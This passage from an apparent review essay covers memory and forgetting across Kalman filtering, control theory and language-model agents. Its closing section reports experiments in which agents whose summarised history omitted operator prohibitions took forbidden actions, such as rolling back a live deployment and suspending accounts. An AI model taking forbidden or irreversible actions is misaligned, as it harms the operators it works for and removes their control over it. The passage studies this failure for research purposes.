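where $y_n$ is the latest reading, $K_n$ is the gain and $P_n$ is the filter's calculation of its own mean squared error. The result is simply the average of all the readings so far.

The weakness is that $P_n$ depends on the model and the number of readings but not on whether the predictions have been correct. Suppose again that the quantity really rises by 0.1 a step. After 400 readings, the filter's calculated standard error is 0.05, but its estimate is about 20 too low. The gain has fallen to 1/400, so a reading that misses the prediction by 20 moves the estimate by only 0.05. The true value rises by 0.1 in the same step, so the gap keeps growing. Engineers call this divergence. It is a particularly bad failure because an operator who checks the filter's reported uncertainty will see it shrinking while the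 error grows.

*Limited Memory Optimal Filtering* (Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues, 1968), a report for NASA, showed that a filter with a slightly wrong model can limit its errors by discarding old readings. The simulation covered 70 hours in which a spacecraft travels straight away from Earth and begins to fall back. The filter received a distance reading every six minutes, apart from a 20-hour gap, and its value for the strength of Earth's gravity was off by less than 0.1%. With an ordinary Kalman filter, the position error grew rapidly, and the ratio of actual to calculated error grew almost exponentially. A filter that used only the last 10 to 20 readings kept its errors within about two standard deviations of the measurement noise. The report concludes that older data can be "worse than useless" when a model is accurate only over short stretches.

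The limited filter also recovered from a second fault. Its calculated error was wrong at the end of the 20-hour gap, but this mistake disappeared an hour later, when the filter discarded the old data. Even its short memory was slightly too long for the model, though. The ratio of actual to calculated error rose gradually within each batch of readings and dropped whenever the filter discarded a batch. To locate the craft more precisely, the filter would have had to estimate the error in the gravity value.

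Forgetting in such a filter amounts to a subtraction. In one dimension,

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{recent}}}=\frac{1}{P_{\text{all}}}-\frac{1}{P_{\text{old}}},\qquad \frac{\hat{x}_{\text{recent}}}{P_{\text{recent}}}=\frac{\hat{x}_{\text{all}}}{P_{\text{all}}}-\frac{\hat{x}_{\text{old}}}{P_{\text{old}}}$$

where "old" refers to the estimate from the old readings alone, projected forward to the present. For a plain average, this means taking the old readings' total away from the overall total. Doing so at every step would require two Kalman filters running on the whole history, and both would diverge. Jazwinski and colleagues therefore removed old readings in batches of ten and restarted the filter from the result each time.

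### What a window removes and what it lets through

A finite window also removes any single bad reading after a fixed time. Suppose one reading is too high by 10. It raises a six-reading average by 1.67 for six steps and then has no effect. If it arrives as the hundredth reading in an average of the whole past, it raises the estimate by only 0.1, but the error never fully disappears. It is still 0.01 after 1,000 readings and 0.001 after 10,000. The window limits how long the error lasts but makes it larger during that time, so it may be the worse choice for an agent that can do something irreversible in those six steps.

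*On Kalman-Like Finite Impulse Response Filters* (2015) argues that this infinite memory makes the Kalman filter sensitive to model errors, and describes finite-window filters as serious rivals. Some of these filters have the deadbeat property, which means that without noise, the estimation error reaches exactly zero after a fixed number of steps.

A filter can also get most of this benefit by keeping the whole history but giving it less weight. Jazwinski and Bailie (1967), in *Adaptive Filtering*, did this by representing the model's inaccuracy as extra random noise and using the filter's prediction errors to set how much to add, which stops the gain from falling towards zero. In the drift example, a filter that always moves 28% of the way towards the latest reading has a mean squared error of 0.23, the same as the six-reading window. A reading that is too high by 10 raises its estimate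 by 2.8 at first, and 0.004 of that error remains after 20 more readings.

Many practical estimators combine a window of recent measurements with a summary of everything older. *Adaptive arrival cost update for improving Moving Horizon Estimation performance* (2026) describes one such family, in which a term called the arrival cost represents the older measurements. If this term is exact, the estimator gives the same answer as one that uses every measurement. The summary therefore restores the accuracy of a long memory and, if the model is wrong, its errors as well. Similarly, when an agent compacts its history, a false belief that enters the summary can outlast the conversation that produced it, while some of the original instructions may be lost.

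An error can also survive in a value that the program carries forward. *On finite-memory recursive filters* (1970) pointed out that finite-memory least-squares filters are unstable over long runs if they update their previous result at each step, and proposed a modification to stabilise them. A program that keeps a moving total, for example, can save work by adding the newest reading and subtracting the oldest instead of adding up the whole window again. If one addition is wrong by 0.01, every later total is wrong by 0.01, even after all the readings from that time have left the window.

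### Self-conditioning in language models

A language model has no gain that shrinks over time, but its own mistakes remain in its context and affect what it writes next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measures this effect with a task that requires almost no thought. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running sum. If the sum is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the correct answer is −7. The researchers give the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs, so any mistake comes from carrying out the steps.

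If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$ and never corrects itself, it completes $H$ steps without error with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ gives the length of task it can manage:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks. But the real models did much worse than their first-step accuracy suggested. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

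One reason was that accuracy fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous sum, even if that sum was already wrong, so one early mistake alone could not explain the decline. The growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused it. To separate these causes, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

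Even with an entirely correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell further in models of every size. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, because a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

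As a remedy, they used a sliding window that let one model, Gemma3 12B, see only its most recent turns. The model kept going for longer as they shrank the window. This is the closest experimental parallel to the limited-memory filter, although part of the gain may have come from the shorter text rather than from hiding earlier errors.

How much protection a window gives depends on how self-conditioning works. Suppose each mistake in view adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a new one in every later turn. With a window of 100 turns, one mistake directly causes about 0.5 others before it disappears, so the errors die out. With a window of 200 turns, it directly causes about one other, and the failure is cascading. In this case, a short memory would keep the failure local. But the chance of a new mistake might instead depend on the *share* of visible answers that are wrong. A mistake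 makes up a smaller share of a longer window but stays in view for longer, so the two effects cancel and it causes the same number of new mistakes whatever the window's length. The experiment with artificial histories can't distinguish these cases, because at a fixed turn the number of errors and their share rise together.

The sliding-window result has two limits. First, the task needed no distant history. The latest answer contained the running sum and the opening instructions contained the dictionary, so the model lost nothing useful when older turns disappeared. Sinha and colleagues say that a fixed window suits only such tasks.

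The second is that models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the harness removed the reasoning from previous turns, which may also have helped. Gemma3 models that were only told to work step by step still did worse after a history with errors. Asking them to recheck the whole sum each turn helped at first, but filled the context window sooner and led to a sharper collapse. Developers now train most leading models to reason first, so this benefit of forgetting is probably smaller than for the models in the experiment.

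Self-conditioning may still occur in practical work. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks, which other researchers had annotated. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning accounted for about 20% of failures in GAIA, which asks questions that require tools, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. These estimates are judgements about messy records, and an agent may repeat a failed search for other reasons.

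### Errors in a value the agent carries forward

In the running-sum task, a sliding window can hide old mistakes from the model but cannot correct the sum. If the model adds a number wrongly at turn 3, the error carries into the answer at turn 4 and every answer after that, and the newest answer is always inside the window.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested such an error. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a count of the records so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and report whether the code had appeared before. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one count in the model's past answers, at about step 100, to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message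 was preceded by a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

So a correct value from outside the model could fix errors that forgetting could not, but it had to be repeated to work reliably. In another experiment, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, which caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. A reminder before each message prevented these errors completely, while neutral text of the same length did not. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only four stayed correct to the end, another four recovered and then relapsed, and five never recovered.

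A short memory would also have caused errors on the same ledger. Some codes reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, and on one machine the model, with its whole history in view, recognised 132 of 160 such repeats. An agent that could see only the last 50 records would have had to guess. Giving the model a list of the codes seen so far cut recognition errors by about three-quarters on the second machine, but it also made the counter fail in every run. Serval's results come from one synthetic task and one family of small models without reasoning. The reminders came from a program that always had the right count, and a deployed agent would need an equally reliable source.

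### Memories that were once true

A memory can also become wrong because the world has changed. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which having a memory was worse than having none. A simulated agent repeatedly chose a tool for a task and could store what had worked. Each run had four phases of 40 tasks. The right tool stayed the same in the first phase, changed slightly in the second, changed completely in the third, and changed back in the fourth. The task descriptions didn't reveal these changes, so the agent could learn of them only by failing. The experiment compared several memory policies over 50 random streams of tasks. The table gives their success rates in the third phase.

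| Memory policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.210 |
| Keep only the latest success for each kind of task | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 |
| Clear the memory at the exact moment of change | 0.812 |
| Withdraw only the memories that new results contradict | 0.950 |

The last policy, which Zhou and colleagues call revocation, worked best. It tracks how often each stored memory has led to success and stops using a memory if, for example, its recent success rate falls below 34% over at least three attempts. The withdrawn memory stays in an archive, and the agent can restore it if the old conditions return. Clearing all memories after a failure also did far better than keeping them all, which supports the case for forgetting. Revocation did better still because it removed only the wrong memory.

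Forgetting by age did not help here. The agent stored only successes, so after the change its latest success still came from the old tool. Keeping only that memory led the agent to keep choosing the old tool. A policy of preferring recent memories also scored about 0.21.

Remembering everything did harm only during the period of change. Revocation led by 0.740 during the complete change, but by only 0.167 over all 160 tasks. The phases were equally long, so keeping everything was about two percentage points better on average in the other three. That disadvantage of revocation is small compared with the protection it gave during the change, though the benefit would be smaller in a world that changed less often.

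A fixed program, not a language model, made the choices in these tests. This isolates the effect of the memory policy, but it also means the agent could not notice a suspicious memory and ignore it. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for a separate test in which later statements updated earlier facts. Keeping every statement gave 58.3% correct answers, and both a sliding window and clearing after failures gave 58.0%. Overwriting the old version of each fact gave 89.0%, the same as revocation. But in a far longer version of the test, revocation gave no correct answers, while keeping every statement gave 35%.

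*When Memory Lies* (2026) found the same pattern in agents built on models that process both images and text. The agents moved through an environment with lethal cells, using a stored map that was partly outdated. With this map, an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached its goal in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. Without it, the agent succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Fatal runs with the map took about half as many steps as successful ones because the agent walked straight to a cell the map wrongly marked as safe. Removing only the outdated entries raised the success rate by 18 to 24 percentage points.

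An agent can remove outdated memories only if it can identify them. Agents usually retrieve memories by their similarity to the question, and someone's old address is as similar to a question about where they live as their new one. In *StaleBench* (2026), similarity search ranked the outdated version of a real fact first 53% of the time. Overwriting old memories avoids this only if the system detects that two statements concern the same fact, which is harder when one uses a short form of a name.

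Sometimes an agent receives no new statement when a fact changes. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) argues that the agent must then check its memory against the live environment at the moment of use, weighing the effort of checking against the risk of trusting the memory. Checking matters most when the agent acts on the memory rather than just repeating it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, agents using revocation made most of their errors in the first few attempts after the change, before they had enough evidence to withdraw the old memory. Such early errors might do harm if the agent is sending payments to a closed account, though a few failed file conversions do little.

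A short memory also loses evidence of past failures. *AMBER* (2026) compared a memory that the agent rewrites at each step with one to which it only adds, using agents that carry out long tasks on the web. When the environment rejected an invalid action, the rewritten memory still contained a record of the rejection in only 25.6% of runs two steps later, and in 0.8% five steps later. The agent that rewrote its memory repeated the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agent that only added to its memory. Forgetting a rejection may be useful when it ends a grudge against another player, but it doesn't help with a web form, which will reject the same invalid entry every time.

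## How little memory an agent can have before it loses control

Once an agent's memory shrinks far enough, its performance on some tasks gets a little worse with each further cut. On other tasks, it copes until its memory falls below a certain limit, then loses control completely. Statistics has exact results on this, and so does control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system near a desired state.

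### Guessing which coin it is

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. An agent watches an endless series of flips and guesses after each one which kind of coin it is. With unlimited memory, it could count the heads and would eventually almost never be wrong. But suppose its only memory is a dial with $m$ positions. After each flip it may turn the dial, and it must guess from the dial's position alone.

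Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, proved how well the best such agent can do. Their formula depends on how strongly a single observation can favour one possibility over the other. Here heads are 1.5 times as likely with one coin as with the other, and so are tails the other way round. The lowest achievable long-run error rate is then

$$P^*=\frac{1}{1+1.5^{\,m-1}}$$

| Dial positions | Lowest error rate |
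|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.0005 |

Removing one position never multiplies the error rate by more than 1.5, so the agent gets worse gradually until it is only guessing.

*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the machine that gets arbitrarily close to this limit. Heads turn the dial up one position and tails turn it down one. At either end, a flip that points back towards the middle moves the dial only with a small probability $\delta$. With the 60% coin, upward moves are 1.5 times as likely as downward ones at each of the $m-1$ steps between the ends, so in the long run the dial is at the top $1.5^{m-1}$ times as often as at the bottom. When $\delta$ is tiny, the dial is almost always at one of the ends, which gives the formula.

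Without the sticky ends, a ten-position dial would give the wrong answer about 12% of the time instead of 2.5%. But the sticky ends also make the agent slow to adapt. With five positions and $\delta=0.01$, an agent at the wrong end after someone swaps the coins needs about 400 flips on average to reach the other end.

How an agent uses its memory can matter more than how much it has. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that for any memory size, there are problems where every machine of that size without random moves does barely better than chance, while a two-position machine with random moves is almost always right. Outside help matters too. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) reports that an agent with access to an external clock can solve the coin problem with only three positions and an error rate as low as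 desired.

The loss is gentle here partly because the guesses don't affect the coin. A wrong guess loses one point, and the next flip is as informative as it would have been anyway. Berg and colleagues describe a learning problem of the same kind in which the loss is sudden, as Raz discovered. An agent has to find a hidden string of $d$ bits. Each example gives a random set of positions and whether the hidden string has an odd or even number of ones there. Raz proved that any method needs either a memory on the order of $d^2$ bits or a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$. For 100 hidden bits, an agent with some 10,000 bits of memory can store enough examples to solve them as a set of equations. An agent with little more than 100 bits can wait for examples that contain a single position, but any particular one of these turns up about once in $10^{30}$ examples.

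### A system that doubles its errors

Now suppose the agent has to keep a number near zero, and whatever distance from zero it leaves uncorrected doubles at the next step. A balancing pole behaves roughly like this, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. A sensor sends the agent $R$ bits at each step. If the agent knows that the number lies somewhere in an interval of width $L$, then $R$ bits can tell it which of $2^R$ equal parts the number is in. The system doubles what remains, and unpredictable disturbances add a width $W$:

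$$L_{\text{next}}=\frac{2L}{2^R}+W$$

The agent's action moves this interval towards zero but cannot make it narrower. The table uses a starting width of 1 and $W=1$.

| Bits per step | Width after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 0 | 3 | 2,047 | 2,097,151 |

With two bits the uncertainty settles at $2W$. With one bit it grows without limit, and with none it roughly doubles every step.

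If errors grow by a factor $a$ instead of 2, the width settles at $W/(1-a/2^R)$, provided that $2^R$ is larger than $a$. This condition, $R>\log_2 a$, is the data-rate theorem. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with an influential version for bounded disturbances, and Nair and Evans with the extension to disturbances of any size. In a system with many components, the required rate is the sum of $\log_2 a$ over only the components that grow, because the others die out by themselves.

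The theorem allows the controller unlimited memory and computing power, so no amount of cleverness makes up for the missing bits.

An agent just above the limit is brittle in the sense defined earlier. An example is an agent that receives a single bit per step, the sign of the number.

| Growth factor $a$ | Width at which uncertainty settles |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | $2W$ |
| 1.5 | $4W$ |
| 1.9 | $20W$ |
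| 1.99 | $200W$ |
| 2.0 | no limit |

With two possible messages per step, raising the growth factor $a$ from 1.0 to 1.5 only doubles the agent's uncertainty, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.0 makes the system uncontrollable. Allowing a third message raises this limit, and the uncertainty at a growth factor of 2 then settles at $3W$. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the minimum number of messages is always the whole-number part of $a$ plus one, even when the disturbances are random and occasionally very large.

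These results are about limits on the flow of information, which is not quite the same as memory size. *Minimum-Information LQG Control* (2016) connects the two by treating memory as another channel, running from the agent's past to its present. An agent cannot know more about the past than its sensors and memory together can carry.

There is also a threshold for the share of whole observations an agent can lose before it loses control. Suppose the agent sees the number exactly but loses each reading with probability $p$. When a reading arrives, the agent can cancel everything except the newest disturbance, but when a reading is lost, the old error doubles and its square quadruples. If the disturbance has a mean square of 1, the mean squared error $E$ satisfies $E=4pE+1$, so it settles at $1/(1-4p)$. The mean squared error is 1.7 when the agent loses 10% of the readings, 5 at 20% and 25 at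 24%. At 25% it grows without limit. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) computed this critical value for a much wider range of systems.

An operator could easily miss this failure because the agent will look healthy at most moments. Even at the critical value, three in four readings arrive, and each brings the error back to almost nothing. Rare long runs of lost readings make the average infinite. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that this is typical of growing systems controlled over unreliable channels. If the channel can never guarantee a message without error, the probability of a large deviation falls at best as a power of the deviation's size. The deviations are therefore heavy-tailed, like the reward errors that made the penalty fail on weak optimisers.

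### Recovering from a rare shock

A controller with a fixed set of responses can work for years and then meet a disturbance it cannot undo. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* points out that a controller which remembers only the last few messages, and makes no random choices, has only finitely many possible actions, so there is a limit to how large a correction it can make. Suppose that limit is 100 and the system doubles any error before each correction. The controller can recover from an error below 100, but a shock that pushes the error to 101 leaves it at 102 after the strongest possible correction, then at 104, 108 and 116.

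Kostina and colleagues designed a controller that survives such shocks with one bit per step, as long as the growth factor is below 2. In normal operation, the bit gives the sign of the number, and the controller assumes that the number lies within a bound it has calculated. Every so often, the bit instead shows whether the number is still within that bound. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and tests much larger bounds, one after another, until it finds one that contains the number. Then it resumes normal operation from the new bound.

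The number keeps growing while the controller searches, so during recovery the loss gets worse before it gets better. Recovery also requires memory, because the same bit means different things at different times. The controller can interpret a bit only if it has stored its place in the schedule and how far it has widened the search. A purely reactive controller would have fewer ways to fail, but it could not recover this way.

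### When six observations are enough

But an agent that can see everything relevant at each moment may need no memory to stay in control. *Feedback Stabilization of Switched Systems* (2026) proves this for systems that jump between several known modes. If a controller that remembers past states and modes can stabilise such a system, some controller without memory can too. Memory does help when one fixed linear rule has to work for two different systems. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (2026) shows that adding memory to the rule strictly enlarges the set of pairs it can stabilise.

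Control is harder when the agent doesn't know the system's behaviour at all and has to learn it while keeping the system under control. Xie and Guo showed in 2000 that whether this is possible depends on how strongly the system can amplify a difference between two states in one step. If the amplification stays below $3/2+\sqrt2$, about 2.91, a single controller that stores every past observation can keep every such system bounded. At or above that value, no controller can handle the whole class, however much it remembers.

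Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, proved that six records are enough for the whole range below the limit. Each record pairs a state with the system's response. At every step, the controller finds the stored state nearest to the current one, assumes the system will respond in about the same way, and chooses an action aimed at moving the system to the middle of the range of states seen so far.

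The controller deletes a record, regardless of its age, when the records on either side of it are within $2R$ of each other, because those two already cover the stretch between them. Here $R$ is at least one-sixth of the range observed so far. If seven records survived, the distances from the first to the third, the third to the fifth, and the fifth to the seventh would each exceed $2R$. Together they would exceed $6R$, which is at least the whole range, so no more than six records can survive.

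In a simulated voltage converter, Yao's controller held two to six records. An earlier method, which kept one record for each small interval of the range, needed 171 to 190 at its finest setting. But the theorem measures memory in records, not bits, and each record contains numbers of unlimited precision. The controller also carries five other numbers forward. The theorem guarantees only that the system stays within some bound, which might be too wide for practical use.

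The memory an agent needs to predict a system depends more on the system's difficult parts than on its size. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan, 2026) presents a predictor whose number of learned parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of components that explode, oscillate persistently or are otherwise hard to summarise. A system with a thousand well-behaved components and three difficult ones therefore takes little memory to predict. The paper also shows that stabilising a broad class of systems with many exploding components requires actions whose sizes differ by an exponentially large factor, which makes the controller extremely sensitive to noise and rounding.

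### Why estimating the state removes the safety margin

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how its actions affect the system. Engineers use a stability margin to measure how far the real effect can differ from the expected one before the system becomes unstable.

A controller that sees the full state can have a generous margin for error. The standard design, the linear-quadratic regulator, minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared effort. In its usual continuous-time form, it stays stable as long as its actions are more than half as strong as expected, with no upper limit. It also tolerates a lag of up to 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) describes this guarantee as valuable because it holds automatically at every flight condition an aircraft's controller has to cover.

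Real controllers often see only part of the state and estimate the rest with a Kalman filter. Combining the filter with a linear-quadratic controller gives an LQG regulator, which is optimal if the model is right. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that these regulators have no guaranteed stability margins, so even a very small error in the model can make the system unstable.

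The proof is a small example with two state variables. Let $m$ be the real strength of the controller's actions relative to what the filter expects, so that $m=1$ means the model is right. Let $f$ measure how strongly the controller reacts to its estimate, and $d$ how strongly the filter reacts to a new measurement. The system can be stable only if

$$1+(1-m)\,d f>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m<1+\frac{1}{d f}$$

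In this example neither $d$ nor $f$ can be below 4, so actions 6.25% stronger than expected always destabilise the system. If both are 10, the limit is 1%. A designer can make the margin as small as they like by choosing larger values. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that a discrete-time version of the example tolerates actions at most 0.07% too strong.

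The difference comes from having to estimate the state. A controller that measures the whole state also measures the result of pushing too hard, and can respond at the next moment. A filter estimates the hidden part of the state by predicting what the controller's last action did. If the action was stronger than the model assumes, the measurement doesn't match the prediction, and the filter attributes the mismatch to a change in the hidden state. The controller then reacts to a change that didn't happen, and the filter misjudges that action too. A mistake of size $m-1$ is therefore multiplied by both $d$ and $f$ in the formula.

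This complicates the case for forgetting. A filter designed for large random disturbances relies more on new measurements and drops old ones faster. Faster forgetting kept a slightly wrong model from ruining the estimate in the spacecraft example, but in Doyle's example it raises $d$ and so narrows the margin. Engineers at the time often assumed more noise because they believed this made a design safer.

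The result does not mean that every LQG controller is fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that in any given problem, a small enough error in the model leaves the system stable and worsens performance only in proportion to the square of the error. How small the error must be depends on the problem, so a designer has to check each controller rather than assume it is robust because it is optimal.

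### Paying for tolerance

In robust control, the designer builds in the margin from the start by specifying how wrong the model might be and looking for a controller that performs acceptably over that whole range. A system with one equation shows the tradeoff. Without control, its error doubles at each step. The controller observes the error and tries to subtract $k$ times its current value, but the real effect is $b$ times as strong as intended, so each step multiplies the error by $2-bk$ before a new disturbance is added. If the disturbances have variance 1 and $2-bk$ lies between −1 and 1, the mean squared error settles at $1/(1-(2-bk)^2)$.

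| Design | $b=0.8$ | $b=1$, as expected | $b=1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the expected case, $k=2$ | 1.19 | 1.00 | no limit |
| Robust, $k=5/3$ | 1.80 | 1.13 | 1.80 |

The robust controller does about 13% worse when the model is right, and worse still when its actions are weaker than expected, but its worst-case loss over the range is 1.80 instead of infinite. The weak optimiser makes the same trade-off when it defends against an imaginary adversary, except that here the designer chooses directly what the adversary may change. The robust controller tolerates model errors by acting more cautiously on the same information.

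The trade-off also appears in gravitational-wave detectors, whose mirrors must be held still with very little added noise. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers with a hand-tuned one. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had a poor margin. Limiting the worst-case amplification of disturbances (an $H_\infty$ bound) improved the margins. By definition, no controller that meets this bound can score better on the original objective than the unrestricted optimum.

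### Errors that die out and errors that grow

Whether an agent with little memory fails gracefully depends largely on whether its uncorrected errors grow. If an error fades or counts only once, as with the coin, less memory usually means a somewhat higher error rate. But if errors grow, the agent needs to receive information faster than they do. An agent that falls even slightly short of that rate eventually loses control, just as it would with no information.

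Tottori and Kobayashi (2024), in *Resource Limitations induce Phase Transitions in Biological Information Processing*, studied both kinds of environment, using a model cell whose memory is noisy and takes resources to run. In one environment, the cell estimates a chemical concentration that drifts back to its average. As conditions change, the best strategy jumps from ignoring the past to using it, but the two strategies perform equally well at the jump, so performance doesn't drop suddenly. If the sensor becomes very noisy, the best strategy switches back to ignoring the past, because guessing the average is safe. In the other environment, the cell chases a target that wanders off without limit. Memory is worth the resources there however noisy the sensor becomes, because even a little information helps keep the distance from growing.

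Besides the environment, the agent itself can make errors grow by correcting them badly. Suppose an error stays the same if left alone and the agent removes a fraction $\alpha$ of it at each step. With up-to-date information, the error dies out for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) shows that when the information is five steps old, $\alpha$ must stay below about 0.285. An agent that tries to remove half the error at each step will keep correcting after the error has gone, so it will overshoot by more each time. With the same delay, an agent that made smaller corrections would eventually eliminate the error.

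### How far this applies to language-model agents

The theorems apply directly only if a language model is part of a control system that engineers can describe with equations. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) considers a model that occasionally adjusts the settings of an ordinary controller. If the system stays stable under small disturbances to its inputs, and the model's errors have a known probabilistic bound, then a weaker guarantee of stability holds for the whole system. How far it can stray depends on the size of those errors and the time between calls to the model. The error bound is the difficult condition, and *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its own assumptions may be hard to verify when a language model makes the decisions.

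For an agent that writes code or answers email, control theory offers only an analogy. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls such an agent a closed loop with the harness as its controller, and defines stability as expected progress that does not decline. This description is useful, but there is no numerical measure of how far a half-finished program is from its goal, and nobody knows the factor by which its errors grow. The number of tokens in a context window also doesn't show how many bits of information the agent has about the present state, because a million tokens may omit a crucial fact that a single tool call may supply. No theorem gives a context length below which a coding agent loses control. The experiment on delayed corrections does not supply one either, because its language models only passed on a correction that a separate program had calculated.

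The analogy does suggest looking at how fast an uncorrected error grows. In the running-sum and ledger tasks, a wrong total stayed wrong by the same amount, a growth factor of 1, and a steady supply of correct values was enough to repair it. But an error can also grow, as when a misconfigured job keeps launching copies of itself on rented servers. If the job's cost starts at $10 an hour and doubles every hour, an agent that checks after three hours finds it costing $80 an hour, and one that checks after twelve finds it costing about $41,000 an hour. An agent whose compacted history no longer mentions the job has no reason to check.

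## Summarised memory keeps the task and drops the prohibitions

For an agent that works under instructions, which information its memory holds matters more than how much, which is what control theory measures. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had their full history with agents that had only a short summary of it. When the summary left out the operator's rules, 87% of runs ended in a forbidden action. When it included them, none of 100 runs did, the same as with the full history.

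### One compaction, step by step

One task was to inspect a failed software deployment and plan a rollback to the previous version. The operator told the agent not to carry out the rollback itself and, if a trial rollback failed, to report the failure and wait for the person in charge of the release. The agent inspected the deployment and ran the trial, which failed. The harness then compacted the history.

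The summary included the goal of getting the service running again, the failed trial, and the fact that a direct rollback was possible, but omitted the prohibition and the instruction to wait. On its next turn, the agent rolled back the live system. When the summary included the rules, which were only a couple of sentences long, the same model reported the failed trial and asked the release owner whether to proceed. Forgetting the goal as well might have done less harm here, because the agent would have had no reason to touch the live system.

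Ying and colleagues left the rules out on purpose, so the 87% measures what agents do once a rule is gone, not how often rules disappear, which depends on how harnesses produce their summaries. According to *Slipstream* (2026), a language model usually writes the summary while the agent waits, and harnesses often compact well before the context window is full because models become less accurate as their input grows.

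Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that compaction shortened conversations of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. The model that writes the summary has to guess which details the agent will need, so *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction about the rest of the session. Under Anthropic's standard compaction prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary should include anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and the next steps. Prohibitions are easy to leave out because they are neither of these, and the summary reads perfectly well without them.

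When a summary omits details of the work, an agent can usually recover them by opening the file to find a function's name, for example, or by running a test again to get its result. The harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does some of this automatically by re-reading up to five recently modified files after each compaction, according to Anthropic's documentation. But a rule that the user typed once exists only in the conversation. If the summary omits it, the agent has nowhere to look it up and no sign that it is missing.

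*KVMem* (2026) gives a general reason why a summary cannot be guaranteed to keep what matters. Compaction discards information, so two different histories $H_1$ and $H_2$ can produce the same summary, $C(H_1)=C(H_2)$. If the user forbade an action in $H_1$ but not in $H_2$, the agent sees the same text in both cases after compaction, so it takes the action with the same probability $p$. If the loss is 99 for taking a forbidden action and 1 for not taking an allowed one, the expected losses are $99p$ and $1-p$, and the larger of the two is smallest at $p=0.01$. An agent designed to limit its worst-case loss would therefore treat the absence of a rule as a reason for doubt and nearly always ask first.

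Such an agent would have the safe default that the argument from weak optimisation depends on, but most of the agents that Ying and colleagues tested did not. In ten further kinds of work, from customer refunds to database management, agents without the rules took the forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs, while agents that could see the original rules never took it in another 250 runs. Without the rules, the rate ranged from 30% for the model Hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, both Hy4-preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash received a summary that omitted a ban on suspending accounts. Hy4-preview asked for approval, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash suspended five accounts.

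A separate experiment varied the rules and the available tools independently. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a forbidden action.

| Agent's context | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules present | 0% | 9% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

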